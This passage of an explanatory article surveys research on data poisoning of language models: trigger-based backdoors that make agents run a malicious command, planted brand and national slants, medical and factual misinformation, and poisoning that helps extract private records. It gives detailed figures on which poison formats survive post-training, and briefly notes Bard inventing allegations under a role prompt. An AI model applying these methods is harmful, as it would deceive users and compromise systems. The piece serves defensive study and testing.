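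Hu and colleagues prefer the first measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times, and an attacker who wants to take over a computer needs to succeed only once. The single-attempt figure is more relevant to someone who asks a question once and acts on the answer, as a patient might.

The two columns also show that the hits weren't spread evenly. Suppose that every request to the 1.7-billion-weight model had the same 10.9% chance of a hit on each attempt. The share of requests with at least one hit in 32 would then be:

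1 − (1 − 0.109)^32 ≈ 97.5%

The actual figure was 51.9%. Some requests and some training runs produced the command repeatedly, and others hardly ever did.

The rare-character trigger was much weaker. At the largest size, it succeeded on 10.5% of requests within 32 attempts, and 1.8% of the time in a single attempt. The triggers alone may not explain the gap, because they came with different requests. The file path was part of a request to set up software, where running a downloaded program is a plausible step, while the rare characters were in a note attached to an unrelated task.

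Ordinary testing would probably have missed these backdoors. After post-training, the poisoned agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger, and they scored about the same as clean models on tests of ability. When the trigger was present, post-training even made the backdoor show up more often. With the ordinary-text trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model over 32 attempts rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers explain this rise by saying that the model first had to learn the format in which an agent receives requests. DPO and reinforcement learning then left the rate almost unchanged, at 91.3% and 92.7%.

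### Rules and examples

Hu and colleagues wrote their poison in two ways. One set of documents contained example conversations, as in the experiments by Zhang's team, in which a user's message included the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The other set described the link between trigger and command as if it were an established fact about how a system works, using ordinary technical prose such as a manual page or a note about a software change.

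The second method produced all the results in the table above. The example conversations did far worse. With the ordinary-text trigger, the largest model's success rate over 32 attempts was 3.2%, compared with 92.7% for prose. With the rare-character trigger, it was 0.0%, compared with 10.5% for prose.

The researchers attribute this to the two kinds of document teaching different things. An example conversation teaches the model a way of replying, which post-training tends to overwrite because its thousands of clean conversations teach other ways. A rule in prose teaches the model something more like a fact, which can inform its actions. Clean post-training shows the model how to use a command line but doesn't contradict the false fact.

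The format of the example conversations may also have made them less effective. Chatbots mark the beginning and end of each message with special text, which prose doesn't need. An outside attacker doesn't know which markers a developer will use, so the researchers wrote the conversations in 32 other formats.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The prose documents came in 50 styles and the conversations in only 20, so part of the prose's advantage may come from its greater variety. If the explanation is right, poisoning is harder to defend against, because developers can filter out conversations in odd formats much more easily than a false sentence in a technical note.

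### The same attack with less poison

At 0.1% of tokens, the prose poison amounted to about 500,000 documents. If an attacker tried to place that many through web comments, at the 0.13% chance of inclusion that Graf and colleagues estimated, they would have to try about 370 million pages. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested smaller amounts on the largest model, using the rare-character trigger and one training run for each amount:

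| Poisoned share of tokens | Documents | At least one hit in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The paper bases its statement that the backdoor persists at 0.0005% on the last row. The test used 1,000 requests with 32 attempts each, so a rate of 0.07% is about 22 hits in 32,000 attempts. The model produced no hits on the same tasks without the trigger, which suggests the effect is real. But it's very weak, and 2,500 documents did slightly better than 50,000, which the researchers attribute to noise.

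The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish for Souly and colleagues. A similar amount of poison was therefore enough for one behaviour measured directly after pretraining, but nearly useless for a more complicated one measured after post-training. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents at all three sizes and got no hits after post-training. Their documents were much shorter, at around 200 tokens each, so this isn't a direct test of the earlier result, but it does show that 250 documents are not always enough to create a backdoor that works in a finished product.

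Another run shows how uncertain these numbers are. A model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents, reached 20.8% over 32 attempts with the rare-character trigger. Models of the same size that saw 100 billion tokens and ten times as many poisoned documents averaged 4.0%. With a single run, we can't tell whether the additional clean data diluted the poison, which would contradict the idea of a fixed number, or the run happened to go well for the attacker.

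### Brand preferences mostly fade

Graf and colleagues studied how poisoned web comments would affect a model and got a less worrying result. They tried to make models favour one company over a rival, without a trigger, in three pairs such as Boeing over Airbus. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on about 40 tokens per weight, then used supervised fine-tuning on clean conversations and safety examples.

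As in the product comparisons by Zhang's team, they measured how often a model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's choice. For a clean model this is close to 50%. At a poison rate of 0.1% of tokens, the results were:

| Model size | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning | Share of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points | 40% |
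| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

Poisoning changed the pretrained models by about the same amount at every size, but fine-tuning removed more of the change from the larger ones. After fine-tuning, the poisoned model with 1.3 billion weights favoured the attacker's company 54.0% of the time, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. The researchers used only 20 test comparisons for each pair of companies, so a difference this small could easily be noise.

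Using more poison hardly increased the shift that remained after fine-tuning. At the largest size, poisoning 0.001% of tokens produced a shift of 11.2 points before fine-tuning and 2.3 points afterwards. A hundred times as much poison raised the shift before fine-tuning to 19.0 points, but the shift afterwards to only 2.6.

Writing the poison without conversation labels didn't help it survive fine-tuning either. These texts were as effective as the others in pretraining, but after fine-tuning the shift at the largest size was −0.3 points. This may not conflict with Hu's experiments, where prose succeeded, because Graf's unlabelled texts were still a question followed by an answer. That made them closer to example conversations than to documents that describe a rule.

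### Why some poison lasts

An obvious difference between the lasting backdoors and the fading preferences is that the backdoors have a trigger. Clean post-training data is unlikely to contain the trigger, so it doesn't train the model to respond to it normally, whereas every clean answer about companies or products can weaken an untriggered preference. But a trigger isn't enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues' attack to switch off refusals had one and didn't survive, and Hu's example conversations had one and mostly failed. A trigger isn't always necessary either, since the untriggered preferences in Zhang's experiments did last.

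The type of behaviour matters too. Producing gibberish and copying out a prompt are simple, and Hu's agents only had to reproduce one memorised command. Hu and colleagues say they haven't shown whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to circumstances, such as writing a different security flaw into each program. A preference for one company over another also has no fixed wording to memorise, because the model has to apply it to questions and answers it has never seen.

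The explanation that fits the backdoors best is that post-training corrects the behaviour it covers. Three of the teams used the same public collection of preferred and rejected answers, called HH-RLHF, which is largely about refusing harmful requests:

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Effect of clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | Removed the measurable effect |
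| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | A backdoor in refusals | Deactivated it |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a malicious command | DPO changed the success rate only from 92.0% to 91.3% |

Safety training removed backdoors that concerned refusals but not one that was unrelated to them. The teams used different models, amounts of poison and additional training data, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But Souly's small imitation of safety training is consistent with the pattern, since examples that directly opposed the planted behaviour removed most of it.

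Graf's results fit this explanation less well. The models' preferences about aircraft makers faded, although nothing in the description of the safety and conversation data suggests that it corrected them. Part of the drop may come from the testing, because they questioned each pretrained model in the same format as its poison but questioned the fine-tuned models in a new chat format. If the models had learned the preference mainly as a way of completing one kind of text, the change of format alone would remove some of it.

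Their poison was also repetitive. Each experiment used only 40 short texts. When poison made up 0.1% of the roughly 52 billion tokens that the largest model saw, each text must have appeared more than 20,000 times. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, varied the subject and style of their documents so that the model would apply the rule in new situations.

None of these teams trained a model on thousands of varied documents that state a falsehood as fact, with no trigger, and then put it through full post-training. That attack would suit someone spreading false medical advice. The results for prose suggest the falsehood might last longer than Graf's preferences did, but competition from accurate pages suggests it would need far more poison than a backdoor.

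### Larger models

Commercial models are far larger than those in these pretraining experiments, so it matters whether larger models are easier to poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, studied this in fine-tuning, which let them use models with up to 72 billion weights. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. They gave every model the same amount of data, so any trend came from the models themselves.

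One dataset taught models to comply with harmful requests, another contained hostile answers about a politician, and a third taught models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. The researchers scored each model's behaviour before and after training and estimated how the change varied with the logarithm of model size.

Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster. After five passes through the data, the trend was statistically significant for harmful requests (*p* = 0.001) and political bias (*p* = 0.022). The code backdoor showed the same trend, but it wasn't significant (*p* = 0.129). In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger models were less vulnerable. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that its smallest model may have been unusually easy to poison.

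They didn't test poison rates below 0.5%, and they measured how readily models learn from poison, not whether the effect survives further training. The pretraining studies disagree on how model size affects survival. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors survived better in larger models, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of their planted preferences. Both could be true if larger models learn more from each example. They would then pick up the poison more readily, but also learn more from any clean training that bears on the same behaviour.

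The order of training therefore matters as well as the amount of poison. In Bowen's experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o were trained on poison that had no trigger, with no clean training afterwards, and reached almost the highest possible score for political bias. The clinic's own fine-tuning is also the last stage before patients use the chatbot, so no later training would weaken what it learned from 40 bad examples in those files.

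## How does poisoning make a model state falsehoods?

A chatbot gives false advice when training has made a false continuation more probable than the true one. Poisoning can do this without a trigger, because each false passage in the training data shifts the probabilities a little. A shift too small to change the chatbot's usual answer can still affect other things it writes.

### Two competing answers

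Suppose the clinic's model has to finish a sentence about taking ibuprofen with the blood thinner. It gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.95 and "safe" a probability of 0.05. Researchers often express such a preference as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two:

ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 2.9

This log ratio is positive when the true answer is more probable than the false one, zero when they are equally probable, and negative when the false answer is more probable.

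Each additional training passage on the subject changes the log ratio. In a simplified model with only these two answers, a passage ending in "safe" lowers it in proportion to the current probability of "unsafe", and a passage ending in "unsafe" raises it in proportion to the current probability of "safe". At the start, one false passage therefore has as much effect as 19 true ones (0.95 ÷ 0.05). Training changes a model most where its prediction was furthest off, so passages that contradict a confident model affect it more than one might expect.

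The imbalance shrinks as the false answer becomes more probable. If the mix of passages stays the same, the probabilities settle where the opposing effects cancel out:

| False share of passages on the subject | Probability of "unsafe" | Log ratio | More probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | +2.9 | Unsafe |
| 30% | 0.70 | +0.8 | Unsafe |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | Neither |
| 60% | 0.40 | −0.4 | Safe |

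When 30% of the passages are false, about three patients in ten would read that the combination is safe, because chatbots usually choose their words at random, weighted by probability. Testers who look only at the more probable answer would miss the error.

### Continued pretraining on disputed facts

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tracked this log ratio during continued pretraining, the further training that developers use to update an existing model. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on 52 items of general knowledge, such as the capital of France. For each item, they wrote a plausible wrong answer (Marseille instead of Paris) into texts that imitated encyclopedias, news reports, forums and social media.

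The poisoning ratio in this experiment is the share of false statements in this special training set, which contained only statements of these facts. At a ratio of 50%, half of everything the model saw at this stage was false. In a web-scale experiment with a poison rate of 0.001%, by contrast, nearly all the remaining text is about something else. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how much clean text covers the same fact.

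| Poisoning ratio | Answers giving the false alternative |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Over 55%, and about 64% at most |

The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 55% for ratios of 50–100%, but in the detailed results only ratios of 90% and above reached it. Typically, another 25–35% of answers matched neither alternative, and this share changed little as the ratio rose. The poison therefore mostly replaced correct answers with false ones, without making the models much vaguer.

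Churina and colleagues report that preferences often flipped suddenly after long periods of stability. When every statement was false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps, or 100,000 tokens. Some of the suddenness may come from how they counted changes, since a steady drift in the log ratio counts as a change only when the ratio crosses zero.

Well-known facts shifted more than specialised ones. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a false passage has the most effect on a confident model. It does not show that abundant true pages fail to protect a fact, because the only true pages in the training set were the researchers' own.

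The researchers also tried to locate the change in the network. They copied a clean model's internal state at one layer into the poisoned model at the same point, then let the poisoned model finish. This restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases and worked best in the later layers. The method helps locate the damage, but it isn't a practical repair because it needs a clean copy of the model.

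Besides teaching the model false facts, training on such a narrow set of texts made it worse at following instructions. For example, a poisoned model answered that hockey players hit a "ball", but when the researchers asked for a yes or no, it often gave a long or malformed reply.

### Medical misinformation in web-scale data

Alber and colleagues tested far smaller shares of poisoned data in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They started from the Pile, a public collection of training text, and chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile mentions these topics more than 14 million times, according to TechSpot, in about 4.5% of its documents.

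The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write convincing false articles. They then replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields with these articles in copies of the Pile. Models trained on the altered copies gave more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful answers on medical subjects that the false articles didn't cover.

In the best-known result, researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate. This "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". Tangermann quotes these figures from the researchers' paper in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*.

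Tian and Rizoiu (2026) note in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that the team measured harm through blinded clinical review, in which reviewers judged passages without knowing which model had written each one. Blinding matters because a reviewer who expects a poisoned model to be dangerous may judge its answers more harshly.

The 4.8% figure could be an absolute or a relative increase. If 20% of a clean model's passages were harmful, an increase of 4.8 percentage points would bring that to 24.8%, while a relative increase of 4.8% would bring it to about 21%. TechSpot also reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the 0.001% rate, but this figure is hard to interpret without a comparison with a clean model, because clean models make medical errors too. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test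 on real patients' medication lists in which GPT-4 found 80 clinically relevant drug interactions and the standard method found 280.

The poison rate of 0.001% also understates how concentrated the poison was. The 60 topics averaged about 230,000 mentions each in the Pile. For a topic of that size, 2,000 false articles would be close to 1% of the material, nearly a thousand times the overall rate. This comparison is rough because vaccines may not be a typical topic and the models may have trained on only part of the Pile.

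Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate uses 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much training data, so it assumes that the attack's success depends on the poison's share of the data. Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of documents was enough, but they tested a backdoor, which doesn't have to compete with accurate pages. A summary by NYU Langone, Alber's hospital, implies that his team poisoned GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, which doesn't match the other accounts.

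TechSpot reports that neither instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow instructions) nor changing the prompt made the poisoned models safe. This is some evidence that falsehoods that don't need a trigger can survive later training, although commercial chatbots also go through other kinds of post-training.

### Unchanged exam scores

The poisoned medical models did about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks that Alber and colleagues used. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that GPT-4o models fine-tuned on poisoned medical data also scored about the same as clean versions on standard medical tests.

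A benchmark score is an average over many questions, and few of them concern any one fact. MMLU, a widely used test for language models, has 14,042 questions. If poisoning one fact makes a model miss five more questions, its score falls by 0.04 percentage points. A benchmark with no question about ibuprofen and blood thinners wouldn't detect the clinic's problem.

This explanation requires that a fact can be changed without much damage to the rest of the model. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes a case of model poisoning in which researchers edited 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false biomedical facts, with little loss of performance on other biomedical tasks.

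Tian and Rizoiu show how easily testers can misread even a large drop in a benchmark score. They trained a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion weights on false statements about a capital city, and its MMLU score fell by 4.39 points. But the score of a copy trained on true statements fell almost as much. The 0.31-point difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so nearly all the loss came from the extra training rather than the falsehoods.

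### A guessing game about capitals

Benchmarks may miss a planted falsehood, but a tester who suspects a particular one can ask the model about it directly. Tian and Rizoiu studied how well the model's answer predicts its behavior when a decision depends on the fact.

In one experiment, eight open models were trained further on short statements about capital cities. For certain countries, the poisoned version of each model was trained on 1,000 statements naming a false capital, such as Berlin for France, while the clean version was trained on 1,000 statements naming the true one, in the same positions and sentence patterns. The poisoning used no trigger.

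In the direct test, the researchers gave each model the beginning of a sentence about a country's capital and checked whether the true or the false city was the more probable continuation. To test decisions, they built a game called Guess the Capital. A board shows eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among four of those cities. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers, so only the model's answers can change the choice.

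| Model | False capital in direct test | False card chosen, clean → poisoned | Correct card chosen, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
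| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear, 48 billion | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The poisoned models favoured the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct tests, but they chose its card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the clean models. Each figure averages five training runs, which differed widely for some models. Qwen3.5's rise of 2.4 points is smaller than the typical variation between its poisoned runs.

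Most of the gap appears before the rule picks a card. The smallest model gave the false capital every time in the direct test and 94.5% of the time when choosing among all eight cities. When a single yes-or-no question separated the true capital from the false one, its answer favoured the false one only 42.4% of the time, compared with about 28% for clean models. Training on sentences that name a capital had much less effect on answers to questions with a different form.

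The game then filters out some of the remaining errors. Four of the seven questions separate the true card from the false one, and the false card generally needs at least three of those four answers to win. If each answer independently favours the false card with probability 0.424, the chance of that is:

4 × 0.424³ × 0.576 + 0.424⁴ ≈ 21%

The same formula gives about 7% for the clean models' rate of 0.28. Both results are close to what the researchers observed, although the calculation ignores ties and the other six cards. A decision that rests on a single answer, such as whether to tell a patient that a drug is safe, lacks this protection.

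Poisoning also caused errors that didn't involve the false capital. Gemma 2 chose the correct card 26.4 percentage points less often, but chose the false card only 10.3 points more often. In the rest of the lost games, it picked some other city. This can happen when some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, because the combination may fit a third card best. Someone checking those decisions for the planted claim about Berlin would miss most of the added errors.

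### Correct answers, wrong decisions

A model can also pass the direct test even though the poison has changed its decisions. Tian and Rizoiu found this in the two smallest Qwen2.5 models after reducing the poison to 500 false statements per country. The training data also contained 465 true statements about each country's capital, almost as many as the false ones. As the two-answer model would predict, the direct test gave mixed results, with the true capital still ahead in 15 of 33 cases at each model size.

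A tester would have cleared those 15 facts, but in the smaller model they accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the clean version chose the true capital and the poisoned version chose the false one. In the larger model, they accounted for 12 of 18. Between two clean models trained from different random seeds, the same switch happened in only about 3 games at the smaller size and 1.5 at the larger.

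The test missed the change because a fact passed as long as its log ratio stayed above zero. In the smaller model, the average log ratio for the facts that passed fell from 18.4 to 0.15 per token. On that scale, the true capital went from about 100 million times as probable as the false one to only 1.16 times as probable. The average for the facts that failed fell by a similar amount, from 16.4 to −0.30.

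In the smaller model, facts that passed the test affected about as many decisions as facts that failed. After the researchers allowed for ordinary disagreement between clean models, poisoning had turned correct choices into false ones in 6.1% of games for facts that passed and 6.6% for facts that failed. However, these experiments used a lot of poison, with false statements making up about 21% of the training tokens at the lower dose and 35% at the higher one. The results therefore show that poisoning can have these effects, but not how often it would with web-scale data.

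### Teaching the true answer again

A developer who finds a false answer might train the model on the correct one. Tian and Rizoiu tried this after taking the training data of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights and replacing all the true statements about certain capitals with false ones. After corrective training, the poisoned models favoured the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct tests. But in games that involved choosing one of eight cards, they chose correctly only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. Clean models given the same corrective training chose correctly in 88.4% of games.

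After the corrective training, the poisoned models' answers were almost useless, because they answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0% of the others. The training seems to have caused this, since the same models had chosen the correct card in 81.1–93.5% of games before it. They hadn't gone back to the falsehood, as they chose the false capital in only 25 of 825 games.

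This result comes from only one of the nine combinations of model and subject that the researchers planned to test. In six of the others, the models couldn't play the game well enough even before poisoning. In the remaining two, some of the clean models also did badly after the extra training, so the researchers couldn't attribute the poor results to the poison. When they added the false statements alongside the true ones, as would be more likely on the open web, correction reduced the poisoned models' accuracy only from 88.8% to 82.7%.

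Training on other material didn't help either. In one experiment, researchers trained the models further on geography statements that left out the affected countries, and the number of false capitals in the models' answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. The extra training didn't remove the falsehoods because it never contradicted them, much as safety training failed to remove backdoors unrelated to safety.

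### The Australian bushfires

Tian and Rizoiu also tested a falsehood from real life. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police said they had taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related offences, some of whom received only cautions, and had charged just 24 of them over deliberately lit fires.

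The researchers trained a small open model on 100 passages based on these posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. (The paper names the model as Qwen3.5 in its main text but as Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion weights, in its appendix.) They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. They then gave each copy 12 requests, such as writing a short news briefing about the fires, and repeated the whole experiment with three random seeds.

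In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the false posts asserted that police had made arson arrests. Models trained on neutral text did so in 1 of 36 answers, and models trained on corrected posts did so in 3 of 36. Thirteen of the first group's 15 false answers were to requests that didn't mention arson. The three models in that group varied a lot, giving 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12 each, but no model in the other groups gave more than one.

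Only 7 of the 15 answers repeated the figure of 183. Others gave numbers that weren't in the posts, such as 13 or 133 arrests. To find out which part of the posts taught the false story, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately:

| Passages used in training | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
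| 24 people arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people charged | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The models learned the story from the wording, whichever number came with it. A fact-checker who searched only for the inflated number would miss the false claim in the second row.

As training went on, the models trained on false posts repeated the number 183 less often, but the errors based on it persisted. The researchers asked these models how many people had faced charges, and used each reply to decide whether the total exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. Replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96 because many models now answered 133. The poison didn't cause all of these errors, since models trained on neutral text also tended to guess too high and got 68 of 96 decisions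 wrong. Models trained on corrected posts got 48 of 96 wrong.

Models trained on corrected posts still gave a wrong number of charges in 18 of 36 answers. Models trained on false posts did so in 17, and those trained on neutral text, which rarely gave a number at all, did so in 2. Accurate text about an event can teach a small model to make specific claims about it without teaching it the right details.

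### Testing the clinic's chatbot

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 review, concludes that benchmark performance alone "cannot serve as a primary safety signal". It recommends that developers and health systems also test for planted misinformation and check answers against biomedical knowledge bases.

The clinic's staff should ask the chatbot many times whether the blood thinner is safe with ibuprofen and record how often the answer is wrong, because asking once is a weak test. If they have access to the model's probabilities, they can measure the log ratio directly instead. They should also give the chatbot tasks that depend on the fact without asking about it, such as choosing a painkiller from a list or drafting advice for someone with a sprained ankle. They should check the results for any suggestion that the combination is safe, not for a particular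 phrase.

The clinic also needs a copy of the model trained the same way but without the suspect material. In some of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, even models trained only on true statements answered every direct question correctly but failed most of the decisions. Without that comparison, the clinic might mistake ordinary damage from fine-tuning for an attack.

Putting the correct information in the prompt can help, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. When the researchers supplied the correct legal categories, the false-post models made no arrest claims in 12 answers, though 3 still gave the wrong number of charges. All these tests require knowing which subject to examine, and the clinic can't test every fact in medicine this way.

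### Slanted opinions

Poison can also change how a model judges a subject without teaching it a false fact. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) made models treat almost any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. They fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion weights on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, mostly for judging whether a text was favourable or abusive. They then tested the models on negative texts from 13 other datasets, with Bond's name inserted.

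With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the total, a model misclassified 92.8% of these texts as positive. Because a human checker might notice the plainly wrong labels on those examples, the researchers also tried correctly labelled ones, choosing lukewarm but favourable texts that repeated the name. The rest of such a text gives little reason for a positive label, so training ties the label to the name. The error rate was 55.6% with 100 of these examples and 77.6% with 400. Fendley and colleagues use the term "clean label" for attacks like this, in which the poisoned data has to pass a human check.

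The attack also worked with other phrases, even "this talentless actor", and didn't change the models' accuracy on ordinary texts. The consequences could go beyond film reviews. In one of the researchers' examples, a poisoned model found no threat in a sentence saying that people who like James Bond films deserve to be shot.

These models only sorted texts into categories, whereas a modern chatbot can express a slant in its own words. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an attack meant to create such a slant in four newer models, including GPT-4.1. The researchers poisoned a set of 52,000 instruction examples to make the models favour a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom, while appearing to teach them to write concisely. They are concerned about models with secret loyalties, which covertly promote someone's interests. The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted in pretraining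 had a similar purpose, but mostly faded after fine-tuning.

### False claims about private people

The attacker could also try to spread a false claim that one of the clinic's doctors has lost her licence. A literature search found no experiment that planted a falsehood about a named private person. One likely reason is ethical, since a successful experiment would produce a model that defames someone. Tian and Rizoiu state that none of their invented claims refers to a real person.

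Models can make false accusations without being poisoned. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) reports that Google's Bard chatbot declined to answer when asked what a named Stanford researcher was accused of. When the same question began with an instruction to be a great private investigator, Bard produced detailed, false allegations of academic misconduct. A false accusation from the clinic's chatbot would therefore not prove that anyone had tampered with its data.

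Existing experiments give conflicting hints about how easy such an attack would be. If the web has only 5 accurate pages about the doctor, 20 false ones would make up 80% of the material on her, and that share would be far harder to reach for a common drug. But in the experiments by Churina and colleagues, specialised facts shifted less than well-known ones, and 25 pages may be too few for a model to learn anything lasting about her. Researchers could study this without harming anyone by inventing people, training a model on accurate pages about them, and then adding false pages.

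## How can poisoned examples make a model reveal other people's data?

The clinic's attacker also wants one particular patient's record. The record is in the clinic's fine-tuning files, which the attacker can't read but can add to by registering as a patient and sending messages. Those messages can make the finished chatbot more likely to reveal the record, even if they contain none of the record's private details. Here the poison and the private data are in the same training set, whereas some other attacks poison a model before it is trained on the private data.

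### What a model keeps from one record

Training makes a model better at predicting the records it sees. For most text, the model improves by learning patterns that many records share, such as how staff answer questions about appointments. A patient's six-digit record number follows no pattern, so the model can get better at predicting it only by storing something specific to that record.

Membership inference and extraction both exploit this memorisation. A simple membership test checks whether the model's loss on a known text is unusually low. *SoK* (2022), a survey of privacy attacks, distinguishes untargeted extraction, meant to recover any training data, from targeted extraction, meant to recover a specific record.

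Some developers check for memorisation before they release a model. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a memorisation rate, the share of a model's outputs that match its training data. The rate was much lower for Gemma 3 than for earlier models, and Google found no personal information in the matching outputs. Such a test doesn't measure how much more a model would leak if someone had planted training data to make it leak.

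### Exposure

To measure how much of a secret a model has kept, researchers put artificial secrets, called canaries, into its training data. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) developed this method and applied it to Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. The tester lists every value the secret could have, ranks them by how probable the model finds them, and calculates the secret's exposure:

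exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

A six-digit secret has a million candidates, so its exposure can be at most log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9 bits, when the true number ranks first. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. In one experiment, the median number of guesses fell from 9,018 to 230 when the attacker could poison the training data:

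Before poisoning: 19.9 − log₂(9,018) ≈ 19.9 − 13.1 = 6.8 bits

After poisoning: 19.9 − log₂(230) ≈ 19.9 − 7.8 = 12.1 bits

An exposure of zero means the true secret came last. A secret the model had learned nothing about would typically land about halfway down the list, which gives an exposure of 1 bit. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out that exposure also depends on the set of candidates. An exposure of 12.1 bits leaves about 230 guesses for a six-digit number, but about 230,000 for a nine-digit one.

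### Making an ordinary record stand out

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can use poisoned examples to learn more about other people's records. The attacker needs the victim's copy of a record to make as much difference to the model as possible. Flooding the training set with copies of that record doesn't help, because the model would then learn it well whether or not the victim's own copy was there.

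Suppose a very simple classifier labels a picture by a majority vote among the five most similar pictures in its training set. An attacker wants to know whether a victim's photo, correctly labelled "ship", is in that set. They add two copies labelled "ship", two copies labelled "truck", and a slightly altered copy also labelled "truck". When the classifier labels the victim's photo, the four exact copies split the vote evenly. If the photo is in the training set, it casts the fifth vote and "ship" wins. If it isn't, the altered copy takes the fifth place and "truck" wins. The classifier's answer therefore reveals with certainty whether the photo was in the training set.

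Neural networks don't produce such clean ties, but mislabelled copies have a similar effect on them. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, unpoisoned models were at least 99.98% confident that a picture showed a ship, whether or not they had trained on it. After the researchers added 16 mislabelled copies to the training data, confidence in the correct label fell to 0.4–28.5% in models that had also trained on the original and 0–2.4% in models that hadn't. Confidence above 2.4% therefore revealed that a model had trained on the original. The mislabelled copies had turned an ordinary picture into an outlier, and outliers influence a model much more.

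The researchers tested this on 250 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small images. They set the attack to wrongly identify only one in 1,000 of the pictures outside the training set as being in it. At that setting, without poison, it correctly identified 7% of the pictures that were in the training set. Adding eight mislabelled copies of each target raised this to 59%.

Poisoning made the most difference for the pictures that had been safest. For the 5% that were hardest to identify, four mislabelled copies raised the attack's success rate from 0.1% to 43%. Earlier research found that privacy attacks mainly threaten people with unusual records, but an attacker who can poison the data can also target a patient with a typical record.

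Similar poison can reveal a missing detail in a record that the attacker partly knows. In a dataset of demographic information, the attack correctly inferred the gender of 1% of women without poison and 30% with 16 poisoned copies of each target, again with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000. Without poison, the attack did worse than guessing from the other details in the record, so the unpoisoned model didn't seem to reveal any private information.

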